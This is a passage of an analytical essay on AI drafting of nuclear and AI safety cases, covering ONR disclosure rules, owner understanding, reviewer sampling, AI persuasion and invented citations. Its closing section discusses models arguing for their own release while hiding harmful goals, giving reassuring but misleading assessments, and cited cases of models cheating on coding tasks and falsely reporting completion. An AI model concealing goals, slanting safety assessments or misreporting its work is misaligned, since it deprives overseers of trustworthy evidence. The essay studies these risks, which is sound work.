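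The legal and scientific safeguards will be harder to reproduce in AI. The failures may transfer more easily, because they can occur wherever an organisation wants to go ahead and reviewers lack the time or authority to object. Some have already appeared in AI. For example, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 left out an assumption that its argument still needed, much as nuclear safety-case writers have come to treat early assumptions as facts.

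People could also come to believe that an AI model is "safe anyway", as they did with the Nimrod. In its March review, METR based some of its confidence in Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is weak evidence about rare disasters, because a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each month would have about a 94% chance of getting through even three months without one (0.98³).

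The Nimrod's history also shows how the auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire by 31 December could fail. The Ministry of Defence needed an independent adviser and appointed QinetiQ, which signed off BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. An AI company could likewise meet its deadline by hiring auditors who check very little, so the contract should specify which documents the auditors will read, which staff they can question, and whether they can publish their objections.

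## AI drafting and the owner's understanding

The owner of a safety case should understand it, including the parts that contractors wrote. AI systems can now write parts of it too. Text, reasoning or analysis counts as AI-drafted if an AI system produced it, however much it was checked afterwards. The term covers both a sentence that an AI system shortened at an engineer's request and a whole argument that nobody at the company had thought of. Shortening a sentence probably won't affect how well the owner understands its plant, but supplying a whole argument might.

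### Five uses of AI

The effect depends on which work the AI system takes over. In the earlier fuel example, the safety case claims that the cladding stays sealed if a coolant pump fails. An AI system could help with that part of the case in at least five ways:

| Use of AI | Example | Work that the owner's staff may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing prose | Shortening the section on coolant pumps | Choosing the exact wording |
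| Finding and summarising sources | Finding past tests of the cladding and summarising the results | Reading the test reports |
| Writing up an argument that people have built | Turning an engineer's notes into a section of the report | Putting the reasoning into full sentences, which can expose gaps |
| Building the argument | Proposing the reasons why the cladding will stay sealed | Working out what has to be true for the fuel to be safe |
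| Producing the analysis cited as evidence | Writing and running the code that calculates the cladding's temperature | Choosing a method and doing the calculation |

The AI system contributes more of the substance further down the table, but the danger doesn't rise steadily. Even polishing the wording can change what a safety case claims, for example by stating an assumption as fact. A summary of the report that validates the computer code might leave out that the measurements came only from fresh fuel.

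AI-drafted analysis can be easier to rely on than an AI-drafted argument. Engineers already use computer codes to calculate temperatures they couldn't work out by hand, because they can compare the results with measurements. They can do the same with code that an AI system wrote. But they can't check by measurement whether a list of reasons is complete. Somebody has to judge that, and this judgement is a large part of understanding the case. Of the uses of AI, having it build the argument therefore most directly replaces the owner's own thinking.

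### What companies have proposed

AI companies and nuclear companies have promoted AI as a way to license nuclear plants faster. In 2025 Guerra and Khlaaf criticised several of these projects in a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's effects on society. Going by their descriptions, the projects cover different parts of the table:

- Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships, is working with Microsoft on nuclear power at sea. OpenAI's models analyse past licensing documents so that engineers can draft new ones more quickly, then review and refine them. This combines finding sources with writing up. It becomes argument-building if the engineers don't supply the reasoning.
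- A Microsoft proposal shows a user asking a model to describe an image from a plant's licence renewal application, and to adapt a table of permits for a project in Pennsylvania. These are requests for a summary and a routine write-up. But Microsoft also proposed generating application documents for other countries' regulators wherever training data exists, which is far more ambitious.
- Westinghouse, which designs reactors, has trained a model called bertha on its own nuclear data to provide "licensing support". That could mean any of the five uses.
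- Atomic Canyon, which works with two US national laboratories, also promises to streamline the licensing of new plants without making clear which of this work its models would do.

These are critics' descriptions of proposals and announcements, so they don't show how much of any approved safety document an AI system wrote.

AI developers have also used their own models on risk reports. In the clearest example so far, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 compare part of the August 2026 report with internal records. This was checking, which is outside the five uses because the model didn't produce any of the argument. Such a check can improve the owner's understanding if staff follow up the model's criticisms. No licence condition requires a developer to say whether an AI system drafted its risk report, so readers can't assume that people wrote all of a report that doesn't mention AI drafting.

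### ONR's disclosure rule

In its June 2026 guide, ONR asks dutyholders to disclose where and how they used AI in a safety case, and to apply "appropriate oversight" so that the material is fit for purpose and safety is assured. ONR calls these "initial expectations" until it revises the SAPs.

The consultation draft of those principles, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the requirement for oversight but requires less disclosure. The dutyholder would have to disclose AI use only where it had "a substantial influence over content or analysis". An engineer who used AI to correct grammar would probably have to disclose it under the June guide, but not under the draft.

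The narrower rule has a good reason behind it: if a safety case has a thousand notes about corrected grammar, a reader may miss the one about an AI-drafted fault analysis. But ONR doesn't define "substantial", and the amount of text an AI system edits is a poor measure of it. Deleting the word "assume" could change the meaning of a safety case more than polishing a hundred pages.

AI can also have a large influence on a safety case without writing any of the text. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system which faults could affect the coolant pumps, then analyses each fault on the list and writes every word of the report. The list determines what the analysis covers, so a fault missing from the list will also be missing from the report. The engineer might honestly believe there was nothing to disclose.

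The rule leaves several other points open:

- "Compiling" arguments, one of the uses that the guide mentions, could mean assembling ones that engineers have already built, or building new ones.
- ONR doesn't say whether the dutyholder must name the model, keep the instructions it gave, or mark the passages that the model produced.
- "Appropriate" oversight might mean that an expert reads the draft, or that the expert works through the problem separately and compares the answers.
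- ONR doesn't say whether dutyholders must find out how their contractors used AI. A careful dutyholder would put this in its contracts, because it is responsible for the result either way.

ONR's statements about its own use of AI show how little a disclosure can reveal. When it began revising the SAPs, ONR (2025) planned to have specialists review the principles in their own fields before a phase of "AI-enhanced drafting". In July 2026 ONR told consultees that it had used AI, with human oversight, to improve the drafting. The SAPs are not a safety case, so the disclosure rule doesn't apply to them. But if a dutyholder disclosed only this much about a safety case, an inspector wouldn't know which passages to examine, or whether the AI system had changed only the wording.

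An earlier policy could fill some of these gaps. ONR (2024) wanted dutyholders to explain an AI system in proportion to the importance of the safety claim that depends on it. If a conventional system can control the risk by itself, the dutyholder need only show that a failure of the AI system couldn't cause harm. The policy is mainly about AI in plant systems, but the same reasoning works for drafting. An AI summary of a test report needs little explanation if the engineer who relies on it has also read the report, but much more if no person has read it.

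ONR has also received advice from Adelard, a safety consultancy, that drafting tools pose little direct risk. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, puts chat-style models that help to "generate" safety documents in the lowest-risk group, which covers systems with little or no direct effect on the plant's safety functions. Adelard adds that the consequences could still be significant if nobody checks the output, and that the long-term loss of skills needs attention.

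To belong in the lowest-risk group, a system needs a solid argument that its failures can't interfere with the safe running of the plant. This is hard to show for a tool that builds safety arguments, because operators run the plant within limits that come from the safety case. If an AI-drafted analysis sets the limit on reactor power too high, the fuel could overheat even though the AI system doesn't control any equipment. A tool that polishes prose fits in the lowest-risk group, provided someone checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

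### What an owner has to know

Under the draft SAPs, the dutyholder can't delegate its prime responsibility for safety. Another fundamental principle, FP.4, requires dutyholders to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" at their sites. ONR uses "should" in most of the SAPs but "must" in the fundamental principles, because they closely reflect legal and international obligations.

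In the 2014 edition, which Guerra and Khlaaf quote, dutyholders demonstrate that understanding through "a comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment". The draft changes this to "a suitable and sufficient safety assessment", perhaps only because ONR wanted a shorter sentence. The 2014 wording makes it easier to object that a dutyholder skipped the process and obtained the finished assessment from an AI system.

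FP.4 doesn't require the dutyholder's employees to write every page. When suppliers do the work, ONR expects the dutyholder to be an "intelligent customer", meaning it knows when it needs the work and can specify what the supplier should do. Under ONR's guidance on licensees' control of work, the licensee must also be able to review and accept the results.

Suppose a licensee hires a contractor to calculate fuel temperatures after a pump failure. As an intelligent customer, the licensee specifies which faults and which ages of fuel the calculation must cover. When the report arrives, the licensee asks how the computer code's results compare with measurements on old fuel, and sends the report back if there is no good answer. The licensee's staff need to know enough to notice that something is missing, even if they couldn't write the code themselves.

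ONR treats this ability as part of a licensee's core safety capability, the knowledge and experience it must keep inside its own organisation. The people who have it can include contractors who work within the licensee's organisation. The draft SAPs also call for a "design authority", a group of experts with detailed and current knowledge of the plant's design, operation and safety cases. If the licensee relies on an outside company for detailed design knowledge, ONR wants this group to act as the intelligent customer.

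The same approach would mostly work for an AI system. The dutyholder would specify the task, question the result and decide whether to accept it. Judging the supplier is harder. Under the draft SAPs, dutyholders should consider a supplier's technical ability and organisational culture, but an AI system has no career or safety culture to examine. The dutyholder could instead look at how the same version of the system had performed on similar tasks where engineers already knew the answer.

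### Why AI drafting might weaken ownership

The main argument against AI drafting has four steps:

1. Nuclear regulation depends on dutyholders understanding the risks they are responsible for.
2. Producing a safety case builds that understanding, and the finished case shows the regulator that the dutyholder has it.
3. An AI system can produce the text without anyone at the dutyholder doing the work that builds the understanding.
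4. A dutyholder can therefore submit a convincing safety case for a plant it doesn't understand.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that licensing exists so that people reason about a plant's risks, explore the trade-offs between possible designs, and explain why the result is safe. The documents record that reasoning, and producing them is a way to ensure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control those risks. In their view, using AI will not help with any of this, and delegating an organisation's knowledge and sense of ownership is contrary to safety culture.

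Some evidence suggests that working on a safety case builds understanding. While analysing frequent faults in the UK EPR, EDF and AREVA proposed a new protection signal that the regulator judged a significant improvement. Anthropic changed how it trained its models partly because of its first sabotage risk report. But in both examples people learned by working out an argument or answering questions about it, and they might have learned just as much if an AI system had then written up their conclusions. The evidence therefore suggests that developing the reasoning behind a case builds understanding, but not that writing it up does.

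The other half of the second step is that a good safety case shows its owner understands the plant. A good case was always imperfect evidence of this, because consultants could write one for an owner who didn't understand the plant. AI could weaken that evidence further. Suppose 80 out of 100 dutyholders understand their plants well, and that without AI, 72 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20 can produce a coherent safety case. Then 72 of the 76 coherent cases, or 95%, come from dutyholders who understand their plants. If AI lets all 100 produce a coherent case, that figure drops to 80%, the same as the share of all dutyholders who understand their plants, so an inspector would learn nothing about a dutyholder's understanding from the coherence of its case.

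Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that AI systems make too many mistakes for this work, and that checking their drafts would probably take longer than writing without them. But they relied on tests of models from 2024, and on a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Models have since improved so much that these results are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. The argument about understanding doesn't depend on mistakes. Even if an AI-drafted case were entirely correct, the plant's operators might not know which limits matter or why.

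Their criticism of Microsoft is also weaker than it appears. They observe that the user in Microsoft's examples seems unable to read a simple diagram of a water intake, and that nobody so unqualified could work on nuclear licensing. But a company may demonstrate a product with an easy task, which doesn't show who would use it in practice.

The third step is the hardest to assess because it depends on what people do with a draft. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA, who looked for evidence on using language models to write or assess safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman found no studies of how such automation affects the people who supervise it. They warned that automation would change people's role rather than remove it, and might give them a task they were likely to fail.

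### Would the time saved go to better judgement?

Supporters of these tools reply that experts spend too much time on paperwork. In *Revolutionising nuclear safety documentation*, the consultants Antrobus and Van Gelderen argue that AI should support engineers, not replace them. They point out that approving a nuclear document can take more than a year, and that only experts can easily find the links between systems in existing documents. Software could find those links faster. For example, an engineer might ask it how using a crane twice as often would affect the safety claims made for the crane.

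This reply is convincing for finding and summarising sources, which is mainly what Antrobus and Van Gelderen describe. An engineer who learns about a forgotten link between two systems understands the plant better than before. Antrobus and Van Gelderen expect such tools to help train junior engineers, and to answer questions that previously needed an expert. That could free the expert for harder questions, or people could stop asking the expert at all. They acknowledge that AI systems able to generate safety cases on their own would need more work, so their reply doesn't cover that use.

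The dutyholder could use the time saved by AI drafting to cut staff rather than to improve judgement. The *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy*, an outline by a special interest group of the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, proposes guidance on using generative AI to support safety cases. It also proposes a new operating model with "proportionally fewer human resources dedicated to safety case development and safety management".

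Suppose a team of ten engineers spends 60% of its time drafting and 40% on judgement, such as questioning assumptions and comparing designs. That is the equivalent of six people drafting and four exercising judgement. If AI halves the drafting, it takes only three people's time. The effect on judgement then depends on how many engineers the dutyholder keeps:

| Engineers kept | Drafting | Judgement |
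|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

The industry's reply holds if the dutyholder keeps at least eight of the ten. If it keeps five, the team has half as much time for judgement as it had before AI.

The outline does call for safeguards: rules for human involvement when AI affects safety or is used in dealings with the regulator, and ways for staff to report problems when an AI system's output conflicts with their judgement. These safeguards would help only if the remaining staff still had the experience to disagree. Engineers may currently gain some of that experience by drafting safety cases.

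### Does the owner have to be the author?

ONR's practice suggests that owners can understand a safety case without writing it. ONR accepts cases drafted by consultants, and cases that the present staff of a long-lived plant largely inherited from people who have retired, as long as somebody at the dutyholder understands the case and can act on it. The Nimrod case shows the danger of an owner outsourcing much of the work and not reading the result carefully.

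A consultant who builds an argument normally understands it before the dutyholder's reviewer sees it. The consultant can also explain it at a meeting, take responsibility for the answer, or join the licensee's organisation for a few years. If an AI system builds the argument, the dutyholder's reviewer may be the first person to understand it, and if that reviewer only skims the draft, perhaps nobody will. An intelligent customer therefore has to examine an AI-drafted argument more closely than a good consultant's work, even if the two texts are identical.

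An expert who dictates an argument and corrects the AI system's draft is in a much better position. For example, an engineer who dictates the earlier argument about the backup pump that starts within 10 seconds of a power cut already understands that argument, so using the AI system this way does little harm to ownership.

But the draft might add that the pump has its own power supply, which the engineer never mentioned. The argument needs this to be true, since a pump that depended on the failed supply wouldn't start, so the AI system is now building the argument as well as writing it up. If the engineer notices the addition and checks the wiring, the AI system has improved the case. If the engineer assumes it came from the dictation, the case now contains a claim that nobody has checked. An engineer who wrote the paragraph unaided might have stopped to ask where the pump got its power.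 To help the engineer catch such additions, the dutyholder could require the system to list every statement that didn't come from the engineer.

Dictation can also weaken the organisation's understanding of the case, even when the expert's own understanding is unaffected. In the past, a junior engineer might have written up the expert's argument, asked why the pump had to start within 10 seconds, and remembered the answer for years. ONR wants knowledge of the case to stay within the organisation, so a dutyholder that uses AI for this work needs another way to teach the people who will replace the expert.

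Critics of AI drafting would find it hardest to account for an owner who had no part in writing a safety argument but can defend every step of it. This owner understands the argument, and it would be odd to deny that because an AI system wrote the text. Guerra and Khlaaf could reply that such owners will be rare. That may be right, but then the problem would be that owners don't study the safety case, and a dutyholder could correct that without giving up AI drafting.

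Defending every step may still not be enough, because some of what an owner needs to know isn't in any of the steps. An ALARP argument, for example, must also address the safety measures the dutyholder rejected. Someone who built the argument will usually have considered other designs and will remember why they rejected them, while someone who studied the finished text may know only the design it defends. An owner could have defended every step of the UK EPR's original reliability calculation and still had no answer when HSE asked about a non-computerised backup.

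An owner who studies an AI-drafted case this thoroughly will also save less time than the speed of drafting suggests. Suppose a safety case has 2,000 pages and a small team can study 20 pages a day closely enough to defend them. The team will need 100 working days, however quickly AI drafts the case. AI could reduce that time by producing a shorter or clearer case. A dutyholder that plans to save most of the 100 days by reading less closely won't be able to defend its safety case.

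## What AI drafting changes for the reviewer

Nuclear inspectors will probably receive more AI-drafted safety cases. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also written for ONR, lists generating safety cases among the possible nuclear uses of AI. A dutyholder can ask its own engineers how a draft was produced, but an inspector starts with the finished text and examines only part of it. AI drafting could make the inspector's work harder by hiding signs of weak thinking, making arguments too persuasive, introducing unfamiliar errors, and producing more text. It could also make parts of the work easier.

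### When rough writing disappears

People often write badly about things they haven't worked out. Suppose an engineer writes ten clear pages about the loss of a coolant pump, then one muddled paragraph about fuel that has spent years in the reactor. The paragraph is muddled because the engineer has test results only for fresh fuel and isn't sure they apply to older fuel. An inspector who notices the muddle has a reason to ask about the older fuel. If an AI system rewrites all the pages in the same clear style, the inspector loses that clue, even though the evidence is still missing.

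Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, recalled preferring the "worse" safety report and asked why. Bloomfield does not answer the question in the slides, but distinguishes struggle that helps people understand a system from struggle that only slows them down. Bloomfield may have preferred the "worse" report because it showed more of what its writers had struggled with.

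In the earlier sampling example, an inspector who examined 40 of 400 claims at random had a 10% chance of catching the one with a fatal flaw. If the flawed claim reads badly, the inspector might be three times as likely to pick it as any other claim. This is like entering it in the draw three times, which raises the chance of catching it to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). If an AI system polishes every claim to the same standard, the chance drops back to 10%.

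The factor of three is invented, so this is only an illustration. Rough writing can also mislead. Suppose 40 claims read badly because their author was in a hurry. If the flawed claim is one of them, the inspector has about a 23% chance of catching it. If it is one of the 360 that read well, the chance is about 8.5%, slightly worse than with no cue. The cue therefore helps only if the badly written claims contain more than their share of the flaws. They may not, since a good engineer may write roughly in a second language, and a fluent consultant can write well about a plant they don't understand.

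AI drafting may even help some reviewers focus on the argument, by fixing problems with the presentation before they see the case. *LLMs as Judges* notes that people who review very large cases can end up commenting mainly on the presentation and neglecting the argument.

AI drafting may leave its own cues. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained software to tell human-written cases from cases written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The software scored about 0.94, where 1 would be perfect, and the researchers observed that the AI-written cases linked their claims in different patterns. But they had GPT-4o write the claims first and link them in a separate step, so the patterns may partly reflect the experiment. An inspector who knows that an AI system wrote a case also wouldn't know from that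 alone which part of it is weak.

### Does AI make weak arguments more convincing?

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers for seeming right. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that such training could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were correct. That year Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and people found those solutions easier to check too.

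Later work found more side effects of training models to please. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, but in one set of tests it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements that gave a false impression. An inspector might easily overlook such language, for example "the pumps have appropriate protection".

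There is good evidence that AI can out-persuade experts, at least in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

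The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a speaker had made things up barely correlated with the share of that speaker's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

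These participants were online volunteers giving opinions on policies after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas inspectors have training, weeks or months to work, and the right to ask for evidence. AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later. That is less reassuring for a safety decision, because an inspector's mistaken belief only has to last until a hold point is released to affect the decision. The finding about quantity is the most likely to matter for safety cases, since a case can contain hundreds of claims and an inspector checks only some of them.

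Other experiments come closer to review, because participants had to judge whether an AI system's answer was correct. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each group saw the answers with a different kind of explanation, or with none. The acceptance rates given below for wrong answers are derived from the study's accuracy figures.

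| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers, while arguments on both sides helped them distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, each judging four wrong answers, so a difference of 5 percentage points is about five judgements. The models were also old. The results fit Leveson's worry about one-sided safety cases, but they are too weak to show how large the effect on an inspector would be.

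Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that AI explanations can help. Participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, whose answers were right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. Explanations written by experts raised this to 55.5%, and ChatGPT-5's own raised it to 72.5%. People who read the AI explanations corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, still less than half, compared with 27.5% among those who saw only the answers.

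In another of their experiments, on visual puzzles, AI explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The results may differ because readers can check a verbal argument against the words of the question, whereas an explanation of a visual pattern is harder to test. Safety cases contain arguments of both kinds. An inspector can tell from the text whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether a pump really takes 40 seconds to start.

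Making reviewers write down their reasons may not be enough to prevent this. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting AI suggestions for their research proposals. Most of those who rejected a suggestion with an invalid inference had found the flaw, but some of those who accepted flawed suggestions repeated the AI's rationale without judging whether it was appropriate. An inspector's report could likewise repeat a safety case's reasoning yet look like a record of independent judgement.

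Telling an inspector that AI drafted a passage could also change how they judge its argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) told participants that online comments came from a person, an AI system or both, then asked them to rate the logic. Such labels biased people's judgements more than they biased language models' judgements. ONR's disclosure rule is worthwhile despite this risk.

### Invented sources and misused ones

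An AI system can cite a document that doesn't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers. Some references were untraceable even before AI writing tools became common, because of typing errors or incomplete databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.2% to 1.9% of references across four archives. The researchers estimated that these archives alone would gain about 147,000 invented citations in 2025.

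Invented citations are much more common in unchecked model output than in finished papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of the citations were invented. The rates in finished papers are lower partly because authors catch many invented citations and find many sources themselves.

The problem was still growing in 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 invented references in that year's proceedings of a computing education conference, up from 3 the year before. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that 60 of 300 sampled submissions to a 2026 machine learning conference contained at least one AI hallucination.

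Even a low rate of invented references matters in a large safety case. *LLMs as Judges* mentions an air traffic control case that may refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. If each reference had a 0.3% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invented reference would be about 70% (1 − 0.997⁴⁰⁰). Scientific reviewers have been poor at catching them. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology papers from draft to publication, 85% of the invented references survived. A nuclear dutyholder should catch more, because it can automatically check whether each document is in its own archive.

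A citation to a real document that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize medical evidence. Between 94% and 100% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that the review didn't support. Among AI research agents, which search for sources before they write, 55% to 75% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. A fact that is missing from the review may still be true. These figures are also higher than a rate per fact would be, because one bad fact counts against a whole conclusion, but a single bad fact can also make a safety case fail.

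A US trial of AI drafting for nuclear licensing produced a subtler error. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes how the US Department of Energy used an AI tool from the company Everstar to draft a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application. An expert reviewer thought it was about what one would expect of a first draft, but the tool had some trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 290°C and 320°C and must never exceed 350°C. If the draft gives 350°C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the plant with no safety margin. An engineer who knew the plant would be unlikely to confuse the two figures, but a reviewer could easily miss the mistake because both appear in the source documents.

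AI can also change the meaning of a claim when it rewrites the claim in another form. Bloomfield used Google's Gemini Pro to translate 285 real safety claims into a simple logical notation. The translation changed the meaning or lost part of it in 36 claims (13%). For example, one claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations". Translating the claims back into English exposed many of these errors, but not all. If the model turned "somebody performed the assessment" into "the assessment is adequate", the translation back into English would repeat the mistake.

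A model asked to write up a faulty analysis may also defend it. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced, at first endorsed incorrect proofs in economics papers and produced plausible but unfounded arguments for them. The models tested followed the reasoning well once a person pointed out a flaw.

The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even minute errors can compromise nuclear safety thresholds. Some can, but people make such errors too. Greenwell and colleagues found 29 fallacies in nine pages of a human-written safety case. The case for a ban would be much stronger if AI-drafted cases contained more serious errors than human-written ones after the usual checks. None of these studies makes that comparison, and their separate figures for AI and people don't settle the question.

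### Safety cases written by models

Researchers have also asked models to write safety arguments. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA review of the early attempts, covers 14 works, eight of which tested how well the method worked. Some quizzed the model about the notation for safety arguments, although the answers were in online manuals. Others checked whether the model could reproduce part of a human-written argument. But these arguments were small academic examples published before the models finished training, so the models might have been repeating what they had already seen. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that models can write full safety arguments in any field.

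Later studies have used more examples. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared 217 cases that GPT-4o had written using templates with seven that people had written for the same kinds of system. In the two collections, the model's cases had counterparts for 75% and 99% of the elements in the human ones. The links between those elements matched much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The 75% and 99% figures may be too high, because the published method pairs the most similar elements without requiring a minimum similarity.

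Poor links between claims and evidence could be more dangerous than missing content. A safety case might support an accurate claim about old fuel with an accurate report on fuel tests, even though the tests used fresh fuel. An inspector who checked only that the case covered every expected topic would find nothing wrong. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o. People also disagree about how to structure an argument, so a different set of links isn't necessarily worse.

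Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues tested a system that searched a company's documents as it wrote assurance cases, which can cover security as well as safety (*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, 2026). The system produced 70 cases for a real wildfire monitoring product that must comply with EU cybersecurity law. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 49 had no link to a source document.

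Those 49 gaps could be useful because an inspector can see them and they may show the company where its documentation is incomplete. The other 307 pieces of evidence need more care, because the researchers measured only whether each piece had a source, not whether the source was correct or made the case valid.

### More text than anyone can read

When people wrote every page, a long analysis showed that somebody had spent time on it. Length was never good evidence of quality, as Haddon-Cave's complaint about "thud factor" suggests, and AI has made it weaker evidence. Everstar's tool wrote its 208 pages in about a day, work that the Department of Energy said would normally take a team four to six weeks.

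Reading hasn't sped up as much. At the 20 pages a day assumed earlier for close study, reading the chapter would take more than ten working days. When people wrote such documents, writing took longer than reading, so reviewers could usually keep up. Now a dutyholder could produce a revised chapter every working day, and its reviewers would fall more than nine working days further behind with each revision.

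Longer cases also make sampling less effective, even when the added claims are sound. If AI drafting added 400 such claims to the earlier example, the inspector's chance of catching the fatal flaw would halve to 5%.

A safety case that answers dozens of AI-generated objections could also look exhaustive while omitting the most important one. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in a project report. The models identified similar core risks and found the general class of the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, but neither listed that specific defeater. Bloomfield warned about "swamping" and said that the search could displace actual thinking.

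AI could just as well reduce how much reviewers have to read. Everstar's tool can flag missing or inconsistent information across source documents, which a Department of Energy spokesperson said might otherwise go unnoticed through several rounds of human review. For example, a tool like this could flag that one report gives a shutdown time of 2 seconds and another 2.5. The spokesperson gave no figures for how many inconsistencies the tool found or missed, and the department is promoting the technology.

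Bloomfield describes a more ambitious possibility, in which software assembles a safety case from general theories about what makes a system safe. The software could generate every version that meets a given constraint, choose the simplest, and point out evidence that the argument doesn't use. Reviewers would then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the plant. Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting", though Bloomfield's slides also list the objection that the theories may be hard to understand.

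Whether AI makes safety cases longer or shorter will depend largely on what dutyholders want. AI makes it easier to add the defensive analysis that Fingleton criticised, so safety cases will probably grow if nothing else changes. Even if they shrink, people will still disagree about whether shorter cases are safer.

### When a model argues for its own safety

An AI model can help write its own safety case, which a reactor can't do. EDF and AREVA wanted the UK EPR to pass, and the regulator could allow for that bias because it knew who they were and what they wanted. If a model drafts an argument that it is safe to release, part of the argument may be about whether the model is honest and what goals it has, so the reviewer may not be able to allow for its bias in the same way.

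The draft could be misleading for several reasons. A model with a harmful goal that it could pursue only after release would have a motive to hide the goal and argue for release. A model with no such goal might still have learned in training to give good news because people prefer it. A model with neither problem could still fail to test for a weakness that it has itself, and its successor may well have the same weakness if it learned from similar data.

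A reviewer learns very little from a model's assurance that it is safe. Suppose that 90% of models are safe, that safe models write a reassuring draft 95% of the time, and that unsafe models do so 99% of the time because they have more reason to. After reading a reassuring draft, the reviewer should still put the chance that the model is safe at about 90%. The draft is useful only for the evidence in it that someone other than the model can check.

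Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that a model could produce a catastrophically misleading safety assessment even if it isn't secretly working against its developer. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, are mainly concerned with plans to have AI systems do much of the research on making their successors safe. Their argument goes roughly like this:

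1. Assessing a model's safety requires judgements that nobody can check directly, such as how much good behaviour in tests shows about behaviour after release.
2. People make systematic errors in some of these judgements, so a model that learns from their approval will make errors too.
3. Training removes the errors that people notice, so the ones that remain are those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
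4. In most fields, later experience exposes such errors. Here, the developer may discover the mistake only after it has released a dangerous model.

The third step matters most to reviewers because it means finding few errors is weaker evidence than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. For example, an AI system might give a test for hidden goals a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

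Combining evidence from several tests is also harder when the same model designed them all, because they may share a blind spot. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous goal 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot makes them all miss it, the overall chance rises to about 5%, roughly 50 times as high. HSE raised the same kind of objection to the UK EPR's two computer platforms.

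The evidence that models would mislead in this way is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29% of samples. But these were earlier models, and the researchers made the tasks impossible on purpose, so the figures don't show how often a model would slant an argument about its own safety.

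In one contrary example, Anthropic had Mythos 5 check part of the August 2026 risk report, and the model criticised it as too reassuring. But a single critical review of an existing text doesn't show what the model would have written if Anthropic had asked it to make the case for release.

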